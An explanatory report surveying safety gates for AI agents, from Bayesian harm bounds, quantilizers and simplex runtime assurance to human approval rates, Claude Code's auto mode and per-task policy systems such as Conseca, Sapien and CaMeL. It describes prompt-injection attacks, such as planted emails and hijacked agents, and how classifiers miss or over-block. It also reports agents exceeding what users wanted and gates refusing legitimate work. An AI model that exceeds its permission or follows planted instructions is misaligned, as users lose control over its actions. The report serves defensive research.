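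### A bound on the probability of harm

A gate with a 2% threshold permits an action if its probability of harm is below 2%. Nobody knows the true probability, though, and theories that fit the evidence can give different estimates. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories, one of which is correct, without knowing which one. Averaging the estimates can hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts. Using the highest estimate avoids this, but then one far-fetched theory can block almost every action. As a compromise, they use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

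Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by current weight. Keep each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designer accepts. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

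true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

The true theory is provably unlikely to drop off the list. The reciprocal of its weight never rises on average as evidence comes in, so the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that far, its weight stays above α, which keeps it on the list because all the theories' weights sum to 1. This result requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior weight above zero.

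Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from an unchanging source. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one. They do not specify how much data is enough.

Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and give an action harm probabilities of 0.1%, 5% and 90%, respectively. Whether a 2% threshold permits the action depends on the rule used to combine these probabilities.

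| Rule | Estimated harm | Decision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1.4% | Permit |
| Theory with the largest product of weight and harm | 90% | Block |
| Worst theory kept, α = 0.005 | 90% | Block |
| Worst theory kept, α = 0.05 | 5% | Block |
| Worst theory kept, α = 0.10 | 0.1% | Permit |

The last row permits the action only by greatly weakening the guarantee. If the three theories started with equal weights, an α of 0.10 requires δ to be above 0.30, so the bound might fail 30% of the time. A 99% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.003, which keeps all three theories and blocks the action. The weighted average is the right figure if the weights are accurate, but the stricter rule protects against evidence that happens to have been misleading so far.

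Bengio and colleagues tested these gates on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average payout depends on a hidden ten-bit string, which has 1,024 possible values. A payout above a set limit makes the machine explode and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 turns. The agent favours high payouts, which earn it reward but can also cause an explosion.

Over 10,000 episodes, when α was close to 0, the gate rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When α was close to 1, the gate rejected few actions, so the agent died often but earned more, until early deaths began to cut its earnings. For values in between, the gate performed much like one that used the weighted average. The weighted-average gate prevented all deaths when the threshold was low.

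The averaging gate had an advantage it would lack outside the simulation, because the experimenters drew the hidden bits from the same distribution the agent used as its prior. This made the weights accurate by construction. The formal guarantee applies only at cautious settings of α. With 1,024 equally likely strings, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data arrives, and nobody has bounded how much this would hamper an agent. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

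### Risk over a whole task

With a 10% threshold, the agent died often even when the gate used the true probabilities. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of dying within 25 turns is about 93%. At 2% per action, it is about 40% over 25 actions and 87% over 100. To keep the total risk to 2% over 100 actions, the designer can allow each action a risk of 0.02%. The 2% limit holds even if the risks are linked, because the chance of at least one harm never exceeds the sum of the separate chances.

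When risks are linked, the chance of at least one harm can be much lower than it would be if they were independent. Suppose an agent takes the action from the three-theory example 50 times. The chance of at least one harm is about 14%, because the same theory is true every time. Treating each action as a separate 1.4% risk would give 52%. The expected number of harmful actions is 0.72 in both calculations, because if the third theory is true, about 45 of the 50 actions do harm. An agent that stopped after the first harm would avoid most of these, provided that somebody noticed the harm and it was not catastrophic.

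### Scientist AI

A threshold also needs honest risk estimates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. When used to screen another AI's actions, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to harm and block the action if the estimate crossed a threshold.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory. The training data separates facts from records that somebody made a claim, so that the system learns to predict what is true rather than to imitate what people say. Training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. Before releasing an answer, the gate compares the probability of harm if it releases the answer with the probability if it doesn't. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero,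 the research organisation developing the system, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would make at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. If releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm, the gate returns "noprediction" instead.

The 2026 paper measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm. An answer that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million increases the log-odds by about 0.69, while one that raises it from 30% to 35% increases them by only 0.23. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore block the first answer and release the second, though the second adds far more risk. Bengio and colleagues set a floor below which all probabilities count as equal, and a high enough floor would let the first answer through.

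Many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, so the scheme sets a separate limit for the whole run. Designers would have to show how this limit relates to the limit on each answer, for example by dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers. The scheme also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true for an agent in the middle of a task.

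The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would push the risk over the limit despite the gate. This chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training starts, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that this product is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For a mental-health chatbot, they imagine 10,000 safety judgements that must all be wrong. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all being wrong would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem does not assume independence, and one blind spot could produce thousands of errors at once. The theorem also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data.

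LawZero has said there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" in this design. Even if that is right, the tradeoff between strictness and usefulness remains, because someone must still decide whether an accurately estimated risk of 1.4% is acceptable. The 2026 paper acknowledges this for its limit on the whole run. A lower limit allows less risk, but it usually puts more predictors in the dangerous class, which can weaken the theorem's bound. Neither of the two quantities in the bound can be calculated directly, and Bengio and colleagues leave empirical tests to future work.

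### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit harm without estimating it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a baseline, such as a record of how people do the task. It ranks the baseline's actions by how well they achieve the stated goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the best tenth if q is 0.1).

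If the baseline takes action a with probability D(a), a quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any cost c that is never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

Here Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Nobody has to know c, so the bound covers harms the designers never thought of. In the earlier example of Goodhart's law, one plan in 1,000 was harmful, and a system that chose the most profitable of 10,000 plans did harm almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do harm at most 1% of the time, even if all the harmful plans were among the most profitable.

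The bound on harm depends on how often the baseline causes harm. If people cause a disaster in one attempt in 1,000, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 may cause one in ten. The bound also applies only to a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive actions with q at 0.5 can make a particular harmful trajectory 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the baseline. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but requires a baseline of whole plans. A quantilizer can only do things that the baseline might do, and for an open-ended task the baseline may not include any attempt at what the user has asked for.

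Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed goals. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, and an ordinary optimiser learned to fall over. Quantilizers did better than optimisers by the true measure on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, while the tested systems learned from a limited sample of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly.

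### Keeping a way back to safety

A car's controller can safely take many actions that would be dangerous if nobody intervened, as long as the brakes can still prevent a crash. Engineers apply this principle in the simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup and a monitor that switches to the backup when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

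The original design requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each backup plan while the system runs. The system starts with one stored plan that is known to be safe, and then repeats these steps:

1. The capable controller proposes a command.
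2. The backup planner proposes a sequence that starts with this command and ends somewhere the system can safely remain, such as at a standstill.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence against every disturbance in the world model. If it is safe, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
4. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

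Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 65 metres away and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. The controller proposes to hold this speed for one second. This would leave 45 metres, so the decision module accepts the command together with a plan to brake afterwards. The controller then proposes another second at this speed, which would leave only 25 metres. The decision module rejects this, so the car follows the stored plan and stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. If the controller instead proposes a safe way around the obstacle, and the planner can complete the sequence, the controller keeps control.

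Mehmood and colleagues prove that a system with their black-box simplex design stays safe whatever the controller and planner propose, as long as the decision module never accepts an unsafe plan. The proof is by induction, since a safe plan can only be replaced by another safe plan. A decision module that rejected everything would also be safe, so they prove a second theorem about usefulness. It shows that the controller is never overridden if every command it proposes leaves a way back to safety, the planner always finds that way back, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. In one simulation, neural networks flying 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle caused a collision. With the black-box simplex design, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

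An ideal version of this check would permit the same actions as the most permissive safe controller described earlier, without calculating every safe state in advance. A real version also blocks some safe actions, because the planner fails to find an existing way back or the check runs out of time. Both versions need an accurate model of how the system moves.

### What cannot be undone

If an assistant sends an email that reveals a salary, it can apologize, but it can't make the recipient forget the salary. The backup therefore has to come before the irreversible step. If a mail server holds each message for ten minutes, the backup is to cancel the message during that time. The delay only helps if someone notices the mistake in time, and it makes the assistant useless for urgent messages.

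Publishing a result is similarly hard to undo. If the result is wrong, the agent can publish a correction, but some readers will already have acted on the original and others will never see the correction. A correction doesn't help at all when the result is dangerous because it is right. If the agent first sends a private draft to a reviewer, the result can still be withheld, provided the reviewer can be trusted with the contents.

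Files, settings and computer code are easier to restore. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, can edit project files without a safety check because the user can review the changes through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Actions that only read or search also skip the check, as do some that the user has allowed in advance. The check covers the remaining actions, such as most shell commands and web requests. Being able to undo changes is weaker than the simplex guarantee because it repairs damage rather than preventing it. The check also has to cover actions in combination, because two deletions that are each reversible may not be reversible together, as with the folder and its backup earlier.

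### Asking a person

Designers often send the remaining actions to a human. A person who reads each request carefully can use information that the gate lacks, such as whether a database is only a test copy. Most of the recent data on whether people read carefully comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Code used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. In an early count, users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

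A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading requests. If only one request in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. Better evidence comes from a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users may catch more because they are working on their own code and have more to lose, but the decline within sessions is harder to explain that way.

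About 62% of users have at some point turned off approval requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with all requests turned off. For these users, a strict approval rule has given less protection than a looser rule they would have left on.

Anthropic has since replaced most requests with "auto mode", in which a language model judges each risky action. It blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. This is the company's own evidence for its own product, and its earlier tests were less flattering. They also show the tradeoff in numbers:

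| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then careful review of whatever it flags | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions, but the second comes from only 52 cases in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted. If errors were independent, the quick filter would wrongly block something in about 99% of 50-action tasks, and the full check in about 18%. Anthropic chose the full check, which is looser. In most of the misses its researchers examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite its history.

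A wrongly blocked agent can usually try another route, so the block does little harm. To limit repeated attempts at something harmful, auto mode returns to human approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Teams that adopted it submit about 25% more code changes, though teams that were already more productive may have been quicker to adopt it.

Real sessions showed the same pattern as the experiment, with a similar reservation. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An outside test of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions found no successes in auto mode. But in the same test, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against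 the latest models with no extra safeguards, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

People consider some approval requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. A designer could ask for approval once for a whole plan and use a per-task policy to enforce it. A gate could also request approval only when plausible theories conflict, as in the three-theory example, and show the user where they conflict.

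Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment gives little reason to trust such reviews when they follow dozens of routine requests. Reviewers might do much better if requests were rare and explained the danger, but the experiment did not test this.

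## Assistants: rules fixed in advance and rules written for each task

People stop reading approval requests carefully when an assistant sends too many of them, so most of its actions need rules that software can apply without human approval. Developers can fix those rules in advance or have software write a new set for each request. Fixed rules suit a domain-specific agent, which has one job and only the tools for it. It is much harder to list in advance what a general-purpose agent must never do, because it has broad tools and takes any request.

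### Where fixed rules exist

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of tool-using agents. It looks for rules that cover everything the agent does and that someone could check against a record of its actions. For example, an airline's agent must not cancel a flight the passenger has already taken. Of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents, 5 include such rules. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents does, although one has checkable rules for individual tasks.

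Most of the other benchmarks leave the agent to guess the safety rules. Forty-nine of the 80 give no safety instructions at all, and another 19 give only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining them. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the missing rules from the expected answers, but the answers often conflicted. One benchmark for sales software expects the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, but elsewhere expects it to answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both cases.

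A missing rule doesn't prove that nobody could write one, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than companies' needs. But the pattern fits their explanation that a fixed job with few tools leaves a manageable number of things to forbid.

They then examined the rules for an airline's customer service agent, an in-car assistant and an agent that handles medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety rules, so they used language models to draft some. Ordinary code, with no language model making judgements, could enforce 42 of the 51 airline requirements, 17 of the 18 for the car and 34 of the 57 for medical records, or 74% overall. Nearly all of these need only a simple check, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the name of the customer who wants to cancel it.

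The remaining requirements cover matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. One bars the airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A developer could make this checkable by blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "I want my money back" would not be offered any.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) reports a similar limit for the in-car assistant. Code can check that the agent asked the driver a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. Putting the rules in code removed mistakes but didn't make the agent much more consistent. Compared with the baseline, the share of tasks it completed at least once in three tries rose 13.3 percentage points to 80%, while the share it completed in all three tries rose only 3.3 points to 53.3%.

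### Whether enforcement costs useful work

Hong and colleagues ran each benchmark with the rules only in the agent's instructions, and again with code enforcing them as well.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without enforcement | Tasks completed without enforcement | Tasks completed with enforcement | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | No (p = 0.18) |
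| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | No (p = 1.00) |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | Yes (p < 0.01) |

With enforcement, no run could break these rules because the code rejected any call that would have. Task success rose in all four comparisons, but the airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, too few to reliably detect a modest loss or gain.

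Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps because it tells the agent which rule it was about to break. The agent can then try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, tested the effect of such feedback with a gate of their own. They kept the rules the same and changed only what happened after a violation:

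- If the gate ended the run, task success fell 36.2 points below that of an agent with no gate.
- If the gate let the agent continue but told it only that it had violated a policy, success fell by 10.5 points.
- If the gate explained the violation and pointed to safe sources of information, success rose by 6.5 points.

Attacks almost never succeeded in any of the three versions. The same specification can therefore prevent a great deal of useful work or none, depending on what the agent learns from a denial.

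Part of the gain that Hong and colleagues found comes from how the benchmarks count success. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of the airline benchmark, introduced a measure meant to capture how reliably an agent does its job while following the company's rules. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. An agent that pays the refund fails the task, so a gate that blocks the payment can turn a failure into a success without helping any customer with a legitimate request. The in-car figures may have a similar problem. With enforcement, the benchmark's score for following the rules rose by 14 points and task success by 13.

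The medical tasks provide cleaner evidence, because none of them encourages a violation and the success measure is older than the safety rules. But the table compares two versions of an agent with eight specialised tools. An agent with two general web tools and no enforcement completed 64% of the tasks, which isn't significantly different from 67% (p = 0.27). The results are good evidence that simple rules in a narrow domain need not reduce useful work, and weaker evidence that they increase it.

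Some of the medical checks may also have given the agent part of the answer. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports that the server Hong and colleagues built rejects any order whose stated priority isn't "stat" (immediately). The written rules don't require this. If the benchmark's correct answers do, and the check ran only in the runs with enforcement, its error message revealed the expected priority to the agent.

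### What a block rate leaves out

Mondl and colleagues wanted software to write the checks that Hong and colleagues had written by hand. In their system, a language model reads the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents, and drafts rules in Cedar, a formal language for access policies. A program looks for errors and contradictions, a second language model compares the draft with the original text, and the first model revises the draft. Mondl and colleagues also used a language model to copy some restrictions from the medical server.

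They then applied the rules to recordings of the medical agent at work. In ordinary tasks where the agent tried to write data, the rules blocked 89 of 89 runs with the general web tools and 79 of 84 with the specialised tools. They also blocked 85 of 86 runs in which Hong and colleagues' checks were already active. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to better coverage, since Hong and colleagues had coded only 23 of the 88 written rules.

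That may be right, but a gate that simply forbade writing would have produced almost the same figures. The rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that tried to write (98%), and all 99 runs that tried to write while a simulated user was trying to manipulate the agent. Over-blocking raises the block rate just as protection does.

The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the user's confirmation before a write. If the agent had not asked for confirmation, the gate was right to block the write under the written policy. A live agent could have asked after the block and carried on, but a recorded one couldn't respond. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure usefulness, so their results don't show how many of the blocked tasks a live agent would have finished.

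Other rules would probably hinder a live agent. One, copied from the server, rejects an order marked with any priority except "stat". Another rejects "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. An agent that marks an ordinary order "routine" breaks the first rule, and changing it to "stat" breaks the second, so the agent can satisfy both only by leaving the priority blank. A program that looks for contradictions could miss this conflict because some orders satisfy both rules. A third rule, which fired 346 times, forbids any tool call right after a tool error. If the server reports a denial as an error, this rule forbids the retry that Hong and colleagues credit for their gains.

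*CT0* (2026), which presents language models for cybersecurity, reports tests of a live agent with and without a guard. These tests measure protection and over-blocking separately. Two guards built on those models let through 4 and 2 of 64 attacks, a small difference, but the agent completed 13 of 32 ordinary tasks with the first guard and 22 with the second. With no guard, it completed 23.

Mondl and colleagues found in field tests of their own system that rules that are too narrow can lead developers to turn off protection entirely. They give no figures, but the finding supports the premise that people abandon a system that forbids too much.

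### Rules written for one request

A fixed rule about deleting emails can't suit every request, because deletion is right when the user asks the assistant to clear out junk and wrong when the user asks for a summary. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) therefore proposes writing a separate policy for each request. In the paper's system, called Conseca, a language model reads the request and some information that the developer trusts, such as folder names and email addresses. It then lists the permitted commands, limits their arguments and gives a reason for each limit. Ordinary code checks every command against this policy. The model that writes the policy never reads the contents of emails or files, so text that an attacker plants there can't change the policy.

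Tsai and Bagdasarian tried this on 20 made-up office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy against deletion alone, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none with a fixed policy against all changes, because every task required a change. The researchers also planted an email asking for other messages to be forwarded. The policy against deletion never prevented forwarding, while Conseca permitted it only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

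Conseca's rules can still be crude. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy requires every reply to have "urgent" in its subject line, so it would block a reply with the subject "Re: server down".

Conseca judges each command separately. Sapien, the engine that Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, also writes its policy from the request before the agent starts, but the policy describes whole sequences of tool calls. The earlier refund example, where the payee had to appear in last week's records, needs a policy of this kind. The language has several features that a list of permitted tools lacks:

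- **Order.** A policy can require the agent to read the inbox before it sends anything. It can also let the steps of two unrelated jobs mix freely while keeping each job's own steps in order.
- **Earlier results.** For "pay my Acme invoice", the policy fixes the payee as Acme and requires the amount to match an invoice that the agent has already read.
- **Deferred parts.** If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", nobody knows the tasks until the agent opens the list. The first policy permits only opening it. Sapien then writes rules for the tasks it finds there.
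- **Questions of meaning.** Code can't decide whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The policy can put that one question to a language model, which sees only the two texts.

If an attacker fooled the model that answers such a question, the email could contain a false summary, but the rest of the policy would still hold, so the email could go only to the permitted recipient.

The gate tracks the run with an automaton, much like Schneider's monitor, but also stores the data from earlier calls. Sometimes a call could belong to more than one job. If the user wants the assistant to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and the agent searches the inbox twice, either search could serve either job, so the gate keeps both possibilities open. When the agent forwards a message, the gate checks which search found an Acme invoice and drops the other possibility. The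 agent can therefore work in any sensible order without the policy listing them all.

### What the policies cost and what they exclude

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 mostly short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed 1 to 5 fewer tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. On 20 of the Toolathlon tasks, four models completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. These comparisons slightly understate how much Sapien reduces task completion, because every agent, including those with no policy, had lost access to a tool for running arbitrary Python code, whose effects are hard to limit with rules about arguments.

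To measure security, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is close to measuring the harm a specification allows, since the result doesn't depend on how well the agent resists manipulation.

| Attackers' goals that the policy made unreachable | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
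|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 cases, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 212 cases, one model | 32% | 65% |

The Toolathlon figures are lower because the researchers chose goals that use the same tools as the user's task, such as altering the contents of a file that the agent has to write anyway. A list of permitted tools can do little to block such goals.

On Toolathlon, Sapien excluded about twice as many attacks as the tool list and also let the agents complete more tasks, so its policies were more precise, not just stricter. A tool list either permits a tool for every purpose or forbids it entirely, and the model that writes the list often forbids a risky tool that the task needs. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The tool list forbade sending email as too dangerous, and the task failed because one item required a reply.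 Sapien permitted sending email only after the agent had read the to-do list, and only to the person who had sent it.

The policies that did block legitimate work were often based on a wrong guess about the data. One required the hotel name to be "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database had "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the agents recovered from 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, a permitted call followed only 17 of 54 denials, because most denials blocked the one action the task was about, and the agents had no other way to do it.

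Most of the attacks that remained possible (82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon) depended on the meaning of text. Usually the attacker's goal was to change the wording of something the agent was supposed to write. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fool every language model that read untrusted text, so in practice some of these attacks would fail. The rest of the Toolathlon attacks were possible because policies were looser than necessary. If the same proportions hold for all 212 cases, perfectly written policies would raise the share excluded only from about 65% to about 70%, and excluding the remaining attacks would require better checks on meaning.

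Writing the policy also takes time. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without. On AgentDojo, where tasks are short, averages ranged from 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and from 12 to 62 without.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads anything

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both the agent and its defences rely on current language models. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read. They propose giving up the agent's ability to carry out arbitrary tasks. Once the agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that move towards this goal.

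| Design | What the agent gives up | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from a fixed list of actions | Seeing the results of its actions | Nothing through those results |
| Plan first, then act | Changing the plan after reading | Alter the contents of a planned email |
| Read each document separately | Combining documents freely | Get a document put in the wrong category |
| One model acts, another reads | Letting the acting model see the text | Supply a wrong value, such as a false address |
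| Write a program, then run it | Changing the program after reading | Alter the contents of an email the program sends |
| Drop the user's message before replying | Using the user's own words in the reply | Influence the search that the message started |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the designs to ten kinds of assistant, from a customer service chatbot to a software engineer. The chatbot loses little usefulness, because a company can list the answers it wants to give. An email assistant that has to fix its plan in advance can send today's schedule to the user's boss, but can't read an email and then decide what to do about it.

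CaMeL, which some of the same researchers built, uses the program-writing design. A language model turns the request into a program before seeing any outside data, and a special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Tiffany and colleagues contrast this with Sapien, whose policies permit many trajectories and let the agent choose among them.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while Progent, which controls access to each tool, completed 59. Other tests found CaMeL more useful, partly because researchers set it up differently. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL's success on banking tasks fell to 18 of 48 once its data policies were switched on, because they made many of the tasks impossible. CaMeL also has to write code that handles a tool's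 output before seeing any, so according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers must first document the exact form of every output. This is a modest, one-time job for a known set of tools, but nobody will have done it for tools that an agent comes across while it works.

### Steps the agent discovers along the way

AgentDojo is a lenient test of usefulness, because an agent can plan nearly all of its tasks from the request alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only 6 of the 97 tasks that require a new plan along the way. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all do. For example, an online shop may ask for a one-time code at checkout, so the agent has to open the user's email, which the original request never mentioned. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as "please log in first", so a defence can't succeed by ignoring every instruction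 it finds. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Repeat the user's request after every tool call | 63% | 31% |
| DRIFT (plans first, but can approve changes) | 30% | 0.8% |
| Progent (updates tool permissions during the run) | 7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL scored zero on both measures with all four models in the main comparison, as would an agent that took no actions. Progent completed 25% of tasks with another model, but the researchers found that its mistakes about permissions built up over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

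These figures support the argument that open-ended tasks leave no acceptable middle ground between strictness and usefulness, but two newer systems weaken it. On the same benchmark, *Kairos* (2026) reports that its agent completed 51.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% with no defence, and that attacks succeeded only 1.7% of the time. Attackers could still disrupt users' tasks. When an attack was present, the agent completed 37.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for an agent with no defence.

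The gate that Summers and colleagues built did even better with a different model, completing 61% of tasks with no successful attacks. It records where each value came from. If the user wants to buy the same shirt again, the product number in the shopping cart must come from the user's order history, so a number from an advertisement fails the check even though the purchase looks normal. The agent is otherwise free to log in, fetch a code and complete any other steps the shop requires. This works because the rule restricts only the step that could do harm.

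These results have limits. Summers and colleagues had a language model write the policies, but they corrected the examples it learned from and checked its output by hand, which nobody would do for every request in daily use. On AgentDojo, one model completed fewer tasks with the gate than without it because the policies were too strict. The attacks were standard ones, and Li and colleagues describe the attacks in their benchmark as relatively weak against the latest models. A rate of zero in such a test is less reassuring than Sapien's worst-case figures, which assume the attacker already controls the agent.

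### What a model-written specification guarantees

If the harness sends every call through the gate, a hijacked agent can't execute a call the policy forbids. Tsai and Bagdasarian claim this for Conseca, and Tiffany and colleagues claim it for Sapien. But the guarantee covers only what the policy forbids, and a language model writes the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes its policy writer is safe, which undermines the guarantee. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about all per-task rules. Either a model writes them, which brings back the unreliability the rules were meant to remove, or users have to write formal rules for every request, which few could do.

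Tiffany and colleagues reply that writing a policy is easier and better protected than carrying out a task. The policy writer reads only the request and the tool documentation, so an attacker can't reach it. It also does one short translation instead of dozens of steps. Deferred parts are an exception, because the policy writer reads outside material for them. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that a user who says "do what's on this page" has handed the decision to whoever can edit the page.

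This separation helps a lot against attackers. Sapien's policies allowed about 6% of the attackers' goals on AgentDojo. If attackers took over the agent in 1% of tasks, and their goals were like those in the benchmark, they would succeed in about 0.06% of tasks. Real attackers would succeed more often, because they could choose goals that the policy is likely to allow, such as changing the wording of an email.

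The separation helps less with honest misunderstandings. In the Sapien tests, the same model wrote the policy and carried out the task. If it takes "Bob" to mean the wrong Bob, it may write a policy that permits an email to him and then send one. Two different models would make the same mistake less often, but both could still misread a vague request. For a request like "handle my inbox", the policy has to permit almost anything that can be done with an inbox. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user what they meant before writing the policy, which would bring back some of the questions the policy was supposed to replace.

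A person could also read the policy before it takes effect. In the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, specifications that AI writes reach level 5 only if humans audit every part. Sapien runs without an audit. Conseca can show the user its rules and the reasons for them, but the user will probably read the reason rather than the rule that the gate enforces. In the example about urgent emails, the recipient must be on the list of work contacts according to the reason, but the rule accepts any address at the company, so a user who relied on the reason would think the policy was stricter than it is.

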